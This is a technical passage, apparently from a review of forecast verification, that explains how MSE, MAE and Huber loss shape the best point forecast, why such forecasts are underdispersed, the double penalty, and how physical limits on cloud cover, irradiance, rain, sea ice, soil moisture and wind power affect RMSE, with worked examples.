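*Point forecasting and forecast evaluation with generalized Huber loss* (Taggart, 2022) reports that the Australian Bureau of Meteorology asked its staff to forecast the next day's maximum temperature without saying which summary of the forecast distribution it wanted or how it would score them. When the bureau later had to compare its staff with an automated system, a team wrote down two preferences that it thought the public would share. Five errors of 1 °C are better than four perfect forecasts and an error of 4 °C, and errors of 9 °C and 0 °C are better than errors of 8 °C and 4 °C. MAE contradicts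 the first preference and MSE the second. The team chose a Huber loss that agrees with both. It grows with the square of errors up to 3 °C and linearly beyond that.

The best forecast under Huber loss lies between the median and the mean. In the two-outcome hour, it is 757 W/m² if the loss changes from squared to linear at an error of 100 W/m². A smaller threshold moves the forecast towards the median, 800 W/m², and any threshold of 392 W/m² or more gives the mean, 632 W/m². This compromise is harder to explain to a user than a mean or a median.

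### Why the best forecasts vary too little

Now consider a whole series of forecasts. As before, $s_f$ and $s_y$ are the standard deviations of the forecasts and the observations, and $r$ is their correlation. The MSE is the squared bias plus the variance of the errors, and the usual formula for the variance of a difference gives

$$\text{MSE} = \text{bias}^2 + s_f^2 + s_y^2 - 2r s_f s_y = \text{bias}^2 + (s_f - s_y)^2 + 2 s_f s_y (1-r)$$

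This is the same total as in the earlier split, grouped differently. The middle term is the cost of varying by the wrong amount, and the last term is the cost of varying at the wrong times. The middle term alone would be lowest if the forecasts varied as much as the observations. But the last term grows with $s_f$, so imperfect forecasts pay for every swing they make. Setting the derivative with respect to $s_f$ to zero gives $2s_f - 2r s_y = 0$, and so

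$$s_f = r\,s_y, \qquad \text{RMSE} = s_y\sqrt{1-r^2} \quad \text{if the bias is zero}$$

Unless the correlation between forecasts and observations is perfect, the forecasts with the lowest RMSE are underdispersed, which means they vary less than the observations. If the correlation is zero or negative, the lowest-RMSE forecast is a constant. The table shows the results when the observations have a standard deviation of 250 W/m² and the forecasts have no bias.

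| Correlation | Best standard deviation of forecasts (W/m²) | RMSE at that value (W/m²) | RMSE if forecasts vary as much as observations (W/m²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 225 | 109 | 112 |
| 0.8 | 200 | 150 | 158 |
| 0.6 | 150 | 200 | 224 |
| 0.3 | 75 | 238 | 296 |

Always forecasting the average would give an RMSE of 250 W/m². The forecast with realistic swings has a higher RMSE once its correlation with the observations falls below 0.5, even though it still contains some information.

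This result concerns rescaling a given set of forecasts, but the ideal forecast is underdispersed as well. If a forecaster always reports the mean of a correct predictive distribution, the forecasts have less variance than the observations, and the difference is the average variance that the forecaster could not predict.

Suppose the two-outcome hour occurs every morning for a season, and the forecaster can tell two kinds of morning apart. The chance of clear sky is 90% on two thirds of mornings and 30% on the rest, so the overall chance is still 70%. The mean forecasts are 744 and 408 W/m², and the median forecasts are 800 and 240 W/m².

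| | Standard deviation (W/m²) | RMSE (W/m²) | MAE (W/m²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observations | 257 | – | – |
| Mean forecasts | 158 | 202 | 146 |
| Median forecasts | 264 | 229 | 93 |

The median forecasts vary about as much as the real irradiance. Mayer and Yang say the main statistical difference between the two kinds of forecast is that those tuned for MSE are always underdispersed, while those tuned for MAE have a variance closer to that of the observations. This matters to anyone who uses the forecasts for more than their average. In this season the irradiance is 240 W/m² on 30% of mornings, but the mean forecasts never fall below 408 W/m². A planner who used them to count the mornings below 300 W/m² would find none.

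The rule also applies separately to large and small features. In *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025) split a weather map into waves of different lengths and show that the total MSE is the sum of the MSE at each length. The MSE at each length is lowest when the ratio of forecast to observed amplitude equals the correlation at that length. For example, if the correlation were 0.95 for a broad cloud bank and 0.1 for a field of small cumulus, the forecast with the lowest MSE would keep 95% of the bank's amplitude and 10% of the cumulus field's. Small features become unpredictable sooner, so a model trained on squared error learns to blur them, and the blurring increases with lead time.

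Underdispersion is acceptable if the user needs the mean. The forecasts in the season above predict the total energy correctly, and no other forecast with the same information has a lower RMSE. However, they are smoother than the observations, so they don't show how irradiance will vary during the day.

### The double penalty

Squared error penalizes a misplaced sharp feature twice, once where the forecast put it and again where it actually was, so blurring the forecast can improve the score. Meteorologists call this the double penalty. *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation* (2024) notes that the double penalty applies to shifts in time as well as in space.

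A wave makes the cost easy to calculate. Let the observation be $A\cos x$ and the forecast $A\cos(x-\varphi)$, which has the right amplitude and wavelength but a shift of $\varphi$. Over a full wavelength, the average square of each wave is $A^2/2$ and the average of their product is $(A^2/2)\cos\varphi$, so

$$\text{MSE} = \frac{A^2}{2} + \frac{A^2}{2} - A^2\cos\varphi = A^2(1-\cos\varphi)$$

A flat forecast, which leaves the wave out, has a mean squared error of $A^2/2$. The shifted wave therefore has a larger error than the flat forecast when $\cos\varphi < 1/2$, which means a shift of more than 60°, or a sixth of a wavelength. This is the same threshold as in the table of correlations, because the correlation between the two waves is $\cos\varphi$. At a shift of half a wavelength, the forecast has peaks where the observation has troughs, and its mean squared error is $2A^2$, four times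 that of the flat forecast.

Garg, Gergel and colleagues (2026), in *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen*, derive the squared error of a shifted wave in the same way, but say that leaving the wave out becomes better once the shift reaches roughly half a wavelength. The correct threshold is a third of that, about one sixth of a wavelength. They also estimate that a 50 km displacement adds 1,600 times as much squared error for a wave about 200 km long as for one about 8,000 km long. Their estimate uses an approximation for small shifts, but 50 km is a quarter of the shorter wavelength, and the full formula gives a ratio of about 1,300. Their main point still holds, that the same error in position adds very little squared error for a large weather system and a great deal for a small one.

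A forecaster who doesn't know the wave's exact position can reduce the expected MSE by forecasting a smaller amplitude. If the shift $\varphi$ is equally likely to be anything up to a quarter of a wavelength in either direction, the average of $\cos\varphi$ is $2/\pi$, or 0.64, so the forecast with the lowest expected MSE has 64% of the true amplitude.

An exact copy of an observed feature, forecast in the wrong place, can have a larger squared error than a flat zero forecast. The displacement at which this happens depends on the shape of the feature. *A dataset of one-dimensional idealized probabilistic fields* (2026), a collection of artificial cases for testing scores, uses a single bell-shaped event as the observation. For a bell curve, it happens once the displacement is more than about 71% of the curve's width at half height.

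Cloud shadows have sharp edges. Suppose the clear-sky irradiance is 800 W/m² for an hour and a shadow cuts it to 240 W/m² from 12:10 to 12:25. A forecast that predicts the same shadow ten minutes late is 560 W/m² too high from 12:10 to 12:20 and 560 W/m² too low from 12:25 to 12:35, so it is wrong for 20 minutes. A forecast with no shadow is wrong by the same amount for only 15 minutes.

| Forecast | RMSE, minute by minute (W/m²) | MAE, minute by minute (W/m²) | Error in the hourly average (W/m²) |
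|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow ten minutes late | 323 | 187 | 0 |
| No shadow | 280 | 140 | +140 |

The late forecast scores worse than the clear-sky forecast on both RMSE and MAE, so changing to MAE doesn't remove the double penalty. For any shadow like this one, a late forecast scores worse than a clear-sky forecast if the delay is more than half the shadow's duration. A ten-minute delay therefore scores worse for shadows shorter than 20 minutes. But the late forecast has the hourly average exactly right, while the clear-sky forecast is 140 W/m² too high. Averaging over longer periods removes the double penalty for shifts within a period, but it also ignores when in that period the shadow arrives.

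Suppose the forecaster knows that the shadow will begin at either 12:10 or 12:20, with equal odds. The mean forecast is 520 W/m² from 12:10 to 12:20, 240 W/m² for the next five minutes and 520 W/m² again until 12:35. Its RMSE is 162 W/m². A sharp forecast, which picks one of the two times and shows the shadow at full depth, has an expected MSE with a square root of 229 W/m². The expected MAE is 93 W/m² for both. The mean forecast therefore scores clearly better on RMSE, although it predicts a first drop of 280 W/m² when the real one will be 560. A battery operator preparing for that drop would be better off with the sharp forecast and a warning that its timing is uncertain.

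Antonio (2026), in *Investigating How the Fractions Skill Score and Brier Divergence Skill Score Reflect Forecast Error*, treats the double penalty and underdispersion as the same problem, since in both cases a forecaster can improve the score by making the forecast more uniform than the weather. This gives a useful test for other scores, which have the same problem if shrinking the variation of an imperfect forecast improves them.

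### Judging a forecast by the score it was made for

If each score has its own best forecast, it is not obvious that one forecast should be judged by several scores. According to Mayer and Yang, Kolassa (2020) argues in *Why the “best” point forecast depends on the error or accuracy measure*, a commentary on a large forecasting competition, that grading one set of point forecasts with several error measures makes no sense, and that the only valid measure is the one the forecasts were made to minimize.

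The two-outcome hour supports this view. The forecasters who said 632 and 800 W/m² both knew that the chance of clear sky was 70%. Their RMSEs differ, at 257 and 307 W/m², because only the first reported the mean, so the difference doesn't measure who understands clouds better.

The strict view is harder to apply to forecasts that were not made to target a particular statistic. A numerical weather prediction model computes one possible state of the atmosphere, which is not designed to be a mean or a median. Mayer and Yang propose correcting the raw output separately to minimize MSE and to minimize MAE, then evaluating each version with the score it was corrected to minimize. They also propose a skill score that depends on correlation, which these linear corrections leave unchanged.

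Mayer and Yang are also less strict about reporting. They allow other scores alongside the deciding one because, as they write in *Calibration of deterministic NWP forecasts and its impact on verification* (2023), no single measure can represent every aspect of a forecast's quality. Gneiting similarly welcomes multiple scores if they are all consistent for the same summary, and thinks that a competition with scores for different summaries should let entrants submit a different forecast for each.

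The milder view seems right for describing a forecast, because a user whose costs grow in proportion to the error needs to know the MAE, even of a mean forecast. Kolassa's rule is safer for ranking forecasts, because readers tend to compare models on every score in a table.

Katiyar, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *IMPACT*, trained a neural network to forecast the output of a 205 MW solar plant 10 to 110 minutes ahead. The network produces 99 quantiles and was trained on probabilistic scores, including CRPS. For point forecasts, they took the median and computed its normalised RMSE, normalised MAE and RMSE skill score. Compared with smart persistence, the median forecast reduced the RMSE by 16% and the MAE by 22%. The RMSE reduction may be smaller partly because they scored medians by RMSE, which favours the mean. They could have estimated the mean by averaging the 99 quantiles, which would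 probably have lowered the RMSE without further training.

Their model beat every competitor on both RMSE and MAE, so the mismatch doesn't change the main result, but it matters more for the lower-ranked models. A simple linear model had a lower RMSE than a recurrent neural network (0.1558 against 0.1593) but a higher MAE (0.0847 against 0.0840). Both forecasts were medians, so MAE is the fairer comparison, and the neural network also had the better CRPS.

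Reporting the median instead of the mean raises the expected MSE by the squared distance between them. That distance is at most one standard deviation, so the MSE can at most double and the RMSE can rise by at most 41%. In the two-outcome hour, the RMSE rises by 20%. These figures assume that the predictive distribution is correct. Increases of this size matter when papers report improvements of a few percent.

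*On the Importance of Clearsky Model in Short-Term Solar Radiation Forecasting* (2025) also scores a median forecast with RMSE, although squared error rewards the mean. It compares the median from one probabilistic method with another model at 76 stations, using normalised RMSE and normalised MAE. The median lost on both. Losing on RMSE alone would have been weak evidence against it, but that objection doesn't apply to the MAE result, because absolute error rewards the median. *Machine learning-based probabilistic forecasting of solar irradiance in Chile* (2024) avoids the problem by scoring its median forecasts with MAE, and cites Gneiting for the choice.

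## How physical limits change what an RMSE means

Cloud cover runs from 0 to 1, and the output of a wind farm runs from zero to its capacity. These limits also restrict how large an error can be. An RMSE of 0.2 for such a quantity can be good or worthless, depending on where its average lies between the limits.

### How large climatology's RMSE can get

Let $Y$ be a quantity between $a$ and $b$ with mean $\mu$. Climatology always forecasts $\mu$, so its RMSE is the standard deviation of $Y$. Neither $b-Y$ nor $Y-a$ can be negative, so the average of their product can't be negative either. Multiplying it out gives

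$$\text{Var}(Y) = (b-\mu)(\mu-a) - E[(b-Y)(Y-a)] \le (b-\mu)(\mu-a)$$

The RMSE of climatology is therefore at most $\sqrt{(b-\mu)(\mu-a)}$, and it reaches that value only if $Y$ is always either $a$ or $b$. The two-outcome hour in the previous section is such a case. With limits of 240 and 800 W/m² and a mean of 632 W/m², the formula gives $\sqrt{168 \times 392}$, or 257 W/m², which was the RMSE of the mean forecast.

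For a fraction between 0 and 1 with mean $\mu$, the limit is $\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}$. The last column of the table shows the largest possible RMSE for a forecaster who always predicts zero.

| Mean of the fraction | Climatology, largest RMSE | Always zero, largest RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

A forecaster who never predicts ice, in a place that has ice on 5% of days, gets an RMSE of 0.22 and misses every icy day. In a place with ice on half of all days, the same score would take skill. The same applies to cloud in a desert or in a place that is nearly always overcast.

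These figures are maxima, and the actual RMSE of climatology is often much lower. A fraction spread evenly between 0 and 1 has a standard deviation of 0.29, not 0.50. The limit is looser still for irradiance. *Single-stage joint diffusion of sky images and clear-sky index* (Suwandee and Suwanwimolkul, 2026) forecasts irradiance up to 16 minutes ahead from photographs of the sky. It limits the clear-sky index to between 0 and 1.67, and the index has a mean of 0.73 and a standard deviation of 0.38. The maximum standard deviation from the formula is 0.83, more than twice the actual value, because few hours come near 1.67.

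### Errors near a limit

Suppose a forecast of 0.05 for a fraction equals the true mean. The error, forecast minus observation, can then range from −0.95 to +0.05. In the extreme case where only 0 and 1 occur, there are on average nineteen errors of +0.05 for every error of −0.95. A Gaussian with the same mean and standard deviation as these observations would put 41% of its probability below zero, where no observation can fall.

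The size of the errors also changes with the forecast. By the same argument as for climatology, the variance of the observations around a correct mean forecast $f$ is at most $(b-f)(f-a)$, which falls to zero at either limit. The Gaussian argument for RMSE assumes that errors are symmetrical and all come from one distribution, and neither assumption holds here. An RMSE pooled over many cases therefore mostly reflects the errors in the middle of the range. For example, if only 0 and 1 occur, and the correct mean forecast is 0.05 in half the cases and 0.5 in the other half, the cases with a forecast of 0.5 produce 84% of the total squared error.

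A mean forecast rarely reaches a physical limit, because it can equal 0 only if the forecaster is certain of 0. With a 90% chance of a clear sky and a 10% chance of an overcast one, the mean cloud cover is 0.1, although the actual cover will be either 0 or 1.

AIFS Single, a machine-learning weather model that ECMWF trains on squared error, forecasts partly cloudy skies too often and clear or overcast skies too rarely. *AIFS Single 1.1.0* (Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues, 2026) compares the model's cloud cover with reports from weather stations. The stations most often reported clear or overcast skies, which gives a U-shaped distribution, while the model's distribution was much flatter. ECMWF's *Known AIFS Single forecasting issues* gives the example of stratus, a low sheet of cloud that usually covers either the whole sky or none of it. AIFS usually forecasts partial cover, while ECMWF's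 physics-based model does not.

### The clear-sky index and the height of the sun

Irradiance has a ceiling that moves with the sun, so the same mistake about clouds causes a larger error at noon than at breakfast. Write the forecast as $f_i = \hat{k}_i G_{cs,i}$ and the observation as $y_i = k_i G_{cs,i}$, using the same clear-sky model for both. Then

$$f_i - y_i = G_{cs,i}\,(\hat{k}_i - k_i), \qquad \text{MSE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} G_{cs,i}^2\,(\hat{k}_i - k_i)^2$$

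An error of 0.2 in the clear-sky index is an error of 180 W/m² when the clear-sky irradiance is 900 W/m² and 60 W/m² when it is 300 W/m². The first adds nine times as much to the sum of squared errors as the second.

Over a whole day, the effect is large. For example, a day might have eleven hourly clear-sky values of 100, 300, 500, 700, 850, 900, 850, 700, 500, 300 and 100 W/m², with an index error of the same size in every hour.

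| Clear-sky irradiance | Share of hours | Share of squared error in GHI |
|---|---|---|
| 700 to 900 W/m² | 45% | 82% |
| 500 W/m² | 18% | 13% |
| 100 and 300 W/m² | 36% | 5% |

The same weighting applies to the seasons. If the noon clear-sky irradiance is 850 W/m² in June and 250 W/m² in December, an error in the clear-sky index in June adds about twelve times as much to the squared error as the same error in December. The annual RMSE is therefore a poor measure of winter accuracy.

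Changing from GHI to the index doesn't change the best forecast for a given hour. The weights $G_{cs,i}^2$ are known in advance, so the mean index times the clear-sky irradiance is still the best forecast of GHI. However, the change can reverse the ranking of imperfect forecasts. Suppose two models face one hour at 900 W/m² and one at 300 W/m²:

| Model | Index error at 900 W/m² | Index error at 300 W/m² | RMSE of GHI (W/m²) | RMSE of index |
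|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.3 | 90 | 0.22 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.2 | 134 | 0.20 |

Model A is better for someone selling electricity, since most of the energy comes when the sun is high. Averaged over the two hours, Model B is slightly better at predicting how much light the clouds let through.

An RMSE in W/m² gives little weight to poor forecasts at low sun, while an RMSE of the clear-sky index (GHI divided by clear-sky irradiance) doesn't show how much energy the errors involve. The index also magnifies measurement errors at low sun. If a pyranometer reads 10 W/m² too high, the index is off by 0.2 when the clear-sky irradiance is 50 W/m² but by only about 0.01 when it is 900 W/m². The score also depends on the clear-sky model. A model that runs 10% too high makes every index and its error about 9% smaller, even though the GHI forecast is the same.

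For these reasons, a study that scores the clear-sky index should leave out the hours when the sun is lowest and name its clear-sky model. Suwandee and Suwanwimolkul train their model on the index but convert the forecasts back to W/m² before computing RMSE. They also repeated the evaluation without the hours when the sun was below 10° or 20°, where the clear-sky model is least reliable, and the same method stayed ahead in every comparison between two methods. This is reassuring but not surprising, because RMSE in W/m² gives those hours little weight.

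The choice of divisor also affects training. *Deep Learning Multi-Horizon Irradiance Nowcasting* (2026) divides GHI by the solar constant, the irradiance at the top of the atmosphere. Since that is the same for every hour, a squared-error loss still gives the most weight to hours when the sun is high. Dividing by clear-sky irradiance instead gives every hour equal weight. *FarSky* (2026) lists both choices among its training settings, so models trained under the two settings weight the same hours differently.

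### Clipping

The simplest way to deal with an impossible forecast is to move it to the nearest limit. If every observation lies within the limits, this never raises the squared error. Suppose $f$ is above the upper limit $b$ and $y \le b$. Writing $f-y$ as $(f-b)+(b-y)$ and squaring gives

$$(f-y)^2 - (b-y)^2 = (f-b)^2 + 2(f-b)(b-y) \ge (f-b)^2$$

Clipping therefore lowers the squared error of that forecast by at least the square of the overshoot, and the same proof works for the lower limit. Clipping can't raise the absolute error either, because it moves the forecast towards the observation without passing it. For a predictive distribution, moving any probability that lies outside the range to the nearest limit can't raise the CRPS, because the cumulative distribution then matches the observation's step function outside the range and is unchanged inside it.

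Clipping forecasts to physical limits can lower the RMSE but make the bias worse. Suppose a model's rain forecasts over a desert are +0.2 mm half the time and −0.2 mm the other half, while no rain falls. The RMSE is 0.2 mm and the bias is zero. Changing the negative forecasts to zero lowers the RMSE to 0.14 mm but creates a bias of +0.1 mm. If the forecasts are for six-hour periods, this bias adds up to 146 mm of rain a year.

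Clipping a forecast to an upper limit is guaranteed not to increase its error only if observations never exceed that limit. Clear-sky irradiance is not a true upper limit for GHI, because clouds can add light. If the clear-sky value is 800 W/m², the forecast 880 W/m² and the observation 920 W/m², clipping the forecast to 800 W/m² raises the error from 40 to 120 W/m². An upper limit for irradiance should therefore be well above the clear-sky value.

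Solar studies published in 2026 set different limits on the clear-sky index. Nie and colleagues keep it between 0.05 and 1.5, and Suwandee and Suwanwimolkul between 0 and 1.67. At a clear-sky irradiance of 900 W/m², the first range is 45 to 1,350 W/m² and the second is 0 to about 1,500 W/m². Both ranges allow for ordinary cloud enhancement, but the upper limit of 1.5 would cut off some of the strongest short bursts that Lohmann and colleagues measured.

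The proof covers clipping a forecast, but not clipping the index of an observation. Nie and colleagues use the clipped index to make their smart persistence forecast. If the current index is 1.8 because of a brief burst of light, persistence uses 1.5 instead, which is probably closer to what follows. The cap probably makes the reference forecast slightly better, and so slightly harder to beat.

Other studies adjust the small denominator. Suwandee and Suwanwimolkul replace any clear-sky value below 1 W/m² with 1, and *Physics-Informed State Space Models for Reliable Solar Irradiance Forecasting in Off-Grid Systems* (2026) adds a small constant to the denominator. If the clear-sky irradiance is 2 W/m² and the measured value is 6 W/m², the ratio is 3, and adding 1 to the denominator lowers it to 2. At 900 W/m², the same constant changes the ratio by about 0.1%. *Deep Learning Multi-Horizon Irradiance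 Nowcasting* drops all times when the sun is below 10°, which removes the unstable ratios but also leaves those hours out of the score.

### Limits inside AIFS

A model can also respect its limits during training. In AIFS, a final layer maps raw outputs into the permitted range before the model computes its loss. For rain, it replaces any negative value with zero:

$$f = \max(0, x)$$

where $x$ is the raw output. For cloud cover, it also replaces any value above 1 with 1. Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues (2025), in *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS*, list the limits:

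| Limit | Quantities |
|---|---|
| Zero or more | Total precipitation, solar radiation at the ground, humidity, total water in the air column, runoff |
| 0 to 1 | Total cloud cover, soil moisture |
| Share of total precipitation | Snowfall, precipitation from convection (rising warm air) |
| Share of total cloud cover | Low, medium and high cloud |

The shares keep related forecasts consistent. In an earlier version, the forecast convective rain often exceeded the forecast total rain. The model now forecasts convective rain as a share of the total, between 0 and 1, and multiplies that share by the total.

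The largest measured effect is on rain. The earlier version forecast negative rain in many places and light rain in far too many others. ECMWF already clipped the negative values after training, but this did not reduce the excess of light rain. Moldovan and colleagues explain the excess with the slope of the squared error, $2(f-y)$. The slope is −0.4 both when the model forecasts −0.2 mm and no rain falls, and when it forecasts 0.25 mm and 0.45 mm falls. Training therefore applies the same upward correction in both cases, which keeps pushing dry forecasts across zero into light rain.

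With the limit in place, a raw output of −0.2 counts as a forecast of zero. If no rain falls, the error is zero, so training no longer pushes the output towards zero. The model can therefore use negative values to represent dryness. When Moldovan and colleagues removed the final layer from the trained model, they found strongly negative values over the Sahara that rose smoothly towards zero near areas of rain.

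They retrained the new version without the limit on total precipitation and changed nothing else. In a five-day forecast, the model without the limit gave zero or negative rain at about 10% of grid points, and the model with it at about 30%. The share of points with light rain (up to 0.5 mm in six hours) was about 60% without the limit and 40% with it. They also compared the models for June to August 2023 using SEEPS, a score that sorts each day's rain into dry, light and heavy according to the local climate. The model without the limit scored about as well as the old version, so most of the gain in the rain forecast, which was worth about one day of lead time, came from the limit. The five-day forecast is a small sample for the shares of dry and wet points, but the SEEPS comparison covers a whole season.

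When the raw output $x$ is negative, this method forecasts zero even if $x$ changes slightly, so the model gets no direct correction when it does rain. It can therefore settle on zero in places where a small positive mean would have a slightly lower expected squared error. A forecaster who wants dry places to look dry might accept that, but it moves the forecast away from the mean.

The limit doesn't correct the model's other errors in rain. The new version still forecasts rain above 10 mm a day too rarely, and it separates heavy-rain days from others less well than the physics-based model does. Gupta, Sheshadri and Suri (2025), in *MAUSAM*, compared AIFS and two other machine-learning models with Indian rain gauges and found that the models forecast too much weak rain and too little moderate and heavy rain. Some of that difference is probably unavoidable, because rain averaged over a grid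 cell tens of kilometres wide is more frequent and less intense than rain at a single gauge.

False drizzle also has causes other than squared error. ECMWF found very small, apparently unphysical amounts of rain in dry regions in a second version of AIFS, which is trained on a probabilistic score and produces a set of possible forecasts. Clare, Hahner and colleagues say in *Implementation of AIFS v2* that applying the same limits to that version reduced these amounts.

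The limits did less for clouds. The flat distribution of cloud cover described earlier comes from a model that already keeps cloud cover between 0 and 1. A forecast of 0.5 is within those limits, and it still has the lowest expected squared error when the sky is equally likely to be clear or overcast.

For solar radiation, AIFS sets only the lower limit of zero, so it can exceed the clear-sky value. Its radiation forecasts have the same RMSE as the physics-based model's when made about a day further ahead, except over the Horn of Africa, where ECMWF reports larger and persistent errors. Moldovan and colleagues did not retrain the model without the radiation limit, so the limit's contribution to this gain is unknown. It is probably small, because the large errors in daytime radiation come from clouds rather than from forecasts below zero.

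### Transforms and bounded distributions

Another approach is to stretch the range until it has no ends. The logit transform of a quantity between $a$ and $b$ is

$$z = \log\frac{y-a}{b-y}$$

which runs from minus infinity to plus infinity. A forecaster can train a model on $z$ with squared error and convert the forecasts back, and they will always lie between $a$ and $b$.

Converting the mean of $z$ back does not give the mean of $y$. Suppose a fraction $y$ is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.99. The corresponding values of $z$ are 0 and 4.6, and their mean, 2.3, converts back to 0.91. The true mean of $y$ is 0.745. Forecasting 0.91 would give a worse RMSE than forecasting 0.745, so the right method is to convert each possible outcome back and then average. Medians and other quantiles don't have this problem, because the transform keeps values in the same order.

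The transform also fails at the limits, where $z$ is infinite. Researchers usually move such observations slightly inwards, but replacing 0 with 0.01 gives $z = -4.6$, while replacing it with 0.001 gives $z = -6.9$. That difference of 2.3 is as large as the difference between 0.5 and 0.91 after the transform, so an arbitrary choice about clear skies can influence training as much as a large error in cloud cover. The logit is therefore a poor choice for quantities that often sit exactly at a limit, and also for the clear-sky index unless the upper limit is high enough to include the bright bursts.

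Instead of changing the scale, a forecaster can predict a distribution that fits between the limits. The beta distribution covers 0 to 1 and has two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Its mean and variance are

$$\mu = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}, \qquad \text{Var}(Y) = \frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{\alpha+\beta+1}$$

The variance of a beta distribution is the limit from the start of this section divided by $\alpha+\beta+1$, so it shrinks as the mean approaches 0 or 1. If both parameters are below 1, the distribution is U-shaped, like the distribution of observed cloud cover. But a beta distribution gives no probability to exactly 0 or exactly 1, so a forecaster has to add separate probabilities for completely clear and completely overcast skies.

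A censored distribution handles the limits differently. It starts with an ordinary distribution, such as a Gaussian, and moves all the probability beyond a limit onto the limit itself. A truncated distribution discards that probability and scales up the rest. The two can give very different forecasts. Take a Gaussian with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 mm, and a lower limit of zero:

| Distribution | Chance of exactly zero | Mean |
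|---|---|---|
| Censored | 50% | 0.40 mm |
| Truncated | 0% | 0.80 mm |

Censoring suits quantities that often sit exactly at a limit, such as rain at zero or PV power when the inverter holds it at its rating for hours. Truncation suits quantities that approach a limit but don't stay at it, such as daytime irradiance near zero. A single censored or truncated Gaussian fits poorly if the distribution has one peak for cloud and another for sunshine. Such a quantity needs a mixture of at least two distributions, or a model that predicts many quantiles without assuming a particular shape.

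A forecaster scored by RMSE can still report the mean of such a distribution, which always lies between the limits. Under the censored distribution in the table, the forecaster would report 0.40 mm of rain for a day with a 50% chance of staying dry.

Giving the neglected values more weight in training is a less reliable remedy. Camporeale, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Ambient Solar Wind With a Physics-Informed Learned Inner Boundary*, estimate the speed of the solar wind, the stream of charged particles leaving the sun. Fast streams are rare, and training with plain squared error would underestimate their speed, so the team gave more weight to errors at high observed speeds. The estimates then varied 81% as much as the observations, but they were 26 km/s too fast on average. Gneiting's formula for weights that depend on the observation predicts a bias of this kind.

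### Scores for cloud cover, sea ice, soil moisture and wind power

Other fields with bounded quantities have kept RMSE, changed it or replaced it, depending on which of these problems bothered them most.

For cloud cover, the counts that WMO requires alongside RMSE are necessary because the distribution is U-shaped, so RMSE can favour forecasts that are never right. Suppose the sky is clear on half of all days and overcast on the other half. Always forecasting half cover gives an RMSE of 0.50. A forecaster who predicts either clear or overcast and is right on 70% of days has a worse RMSE of 0.55, and would have to be right on more than 75% of days to beat the constant forecast. Many users would still prefer the 70% forecast, and the counts show the difference between the two.

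Sea-ice forecasters have largely moved from scoring ice concentration, the fraction of a patch of sea that ice covers, to scoring the position of the ice edge. Most patches are either open water or almost solid ice, so the RMSE of concentration depends heavily on how much easily forecast ocean the map includes. Adding permanently ice-free water with nine times the map's original area cuts the RMSE by a factor of $\sqrt{10}$. Goessling, Tietsche and colleagues (2016), in *Predictability of the Arctic sea ice edge*, proposed the integrated ice-edge error instead, which is the total area where forecast and observation disagree on whether the concentration is above 15%. Extra open water doesn't change it.

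Let $O$ be the area where the forecast has too much ice and $U$ the area where it has too little. Then

$$\text{IIEE} = O + U = |O - U| + 2\min(O, U)$$

The error in a sea ice forecast has two parts. One is the error in the total extent of ice, which forecasters often reported on its own, and the other is the error from putting ice in the wrong place. If a forecast has 300,000 km² too much ice on the Russian side of the Arctic and 200,000 km² too little on the Canadian side, the total extent is off by only 100,000 km², but a ship's captain has a forecast that is wrong over 500,000 km².

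Goessling and colleagues found that in climate models, the extent error made up only 22% to 53% of the normal variation in the ice edge, depending on the model and the season. They also tested how well each model could predict its own future from slightly different starting conditions. For September forecasts started on 1 July, about 70% of the normal variation in extent was predictable, but only about 50% of the variation in the edge.

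The integrated ice-edge error is related to squared error. If each patch is coded as 1 for ice and 0 for water, its squared and absolute errors are equal, and the ice-edge error is the mean squared error times the total area. It therefore has a double penalty too. The 15% threshold also loses information, because concentrations of 20% and 100% count the same. Goessling and Jung (2018) extended the method to forecasts that give probabilities of ice. Their Spatial Probability Score adds up, over the map, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for ice, 0 for water).

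Soil moisture presents a different problem. A ground sensor measures a few centimetres of soil at one spot, and a satellite averages over many square kilometres, so the two can differ constantly even when both work well. Entekhabi (2009), in *Performance Metrics for Soil Moisture Retrievals and Application Requirements*, points out that such biases are common and limit which RMSE targets are achievable or meaningful. The field therefore often uses the unbiased RMSE:

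$$\text{ubRMSE} = \sqrt{\text{RMSE}^2 - \text{bias}^2}$$

NASA's SMAP satellite, which has measured soil moisture since 2015, has a target unbiased RMSE of less than 0.04 m³ of water per m³ of soil. A satellite that always reads 0.10 m³/m³ too wet but follows every change perfectly has an RMSE of 0.10 m³/m³ and an unbiased RMSE of zero.

Soil moisture is bounded too, since soil can't hold less than no water or more than its pores allow. A bias of 0.10 in dry soil therefore can't continue when the soil is saturated. The bias varies with moisture, and the unbiased RMSE still includes that variation. Also, in a desert where soil moisture has a standard deviation of 0.03 m³/m³, a constant estimate meets the SMAP target without measuring anything. *Globally estimating root mean square errors in remotely sensed soil moisture* recommends reporting the error relative to the standard deviation of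 the reference data, which would reveal the problem because a constant would score exactly 1 in any climate.

Wind forecasters usually report RMSE and MAE as percentages of installed capacity, which is the upper limit of the output. However, the output depends on wind speed in a way that makes errors very uneven. In a simplified turbine, the output rises with the cube of the wind speed up to 12 m/s and then stays at its maximum until the turbine shuts down in a storm. Forecasting 1 m/s too much wind has these effects:

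| Actual wind | Forecast wind | Error in output (% of capacity) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s | 5 m/s | 3.5 |
| 11 m/s | 12 m/s | 23 |
| 14 m/s | 15 m/s | 0 |

The same skill at forecasting wind gives very different RMSEs of power at different farms. Dividing by capacity doesn't remove that difference, or the effect of the average output. If a farm produces 10% of its capacity on average, the RMSE of climatology can't exceed 30% of capacity, but at 40% average output the limit is 49%. Forecasts for a poor site can therefore look accurate because its turbines are often still.

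## Skill scores that compare RMSE with a simple reference forecast

A solar forecast can have a low RMSE because the model is good or because the weather at the site hardly changes. A skill score helps separate these two causes by comparing the forecast's error with that of a simple reference forecast for the same place and period.

### The formula

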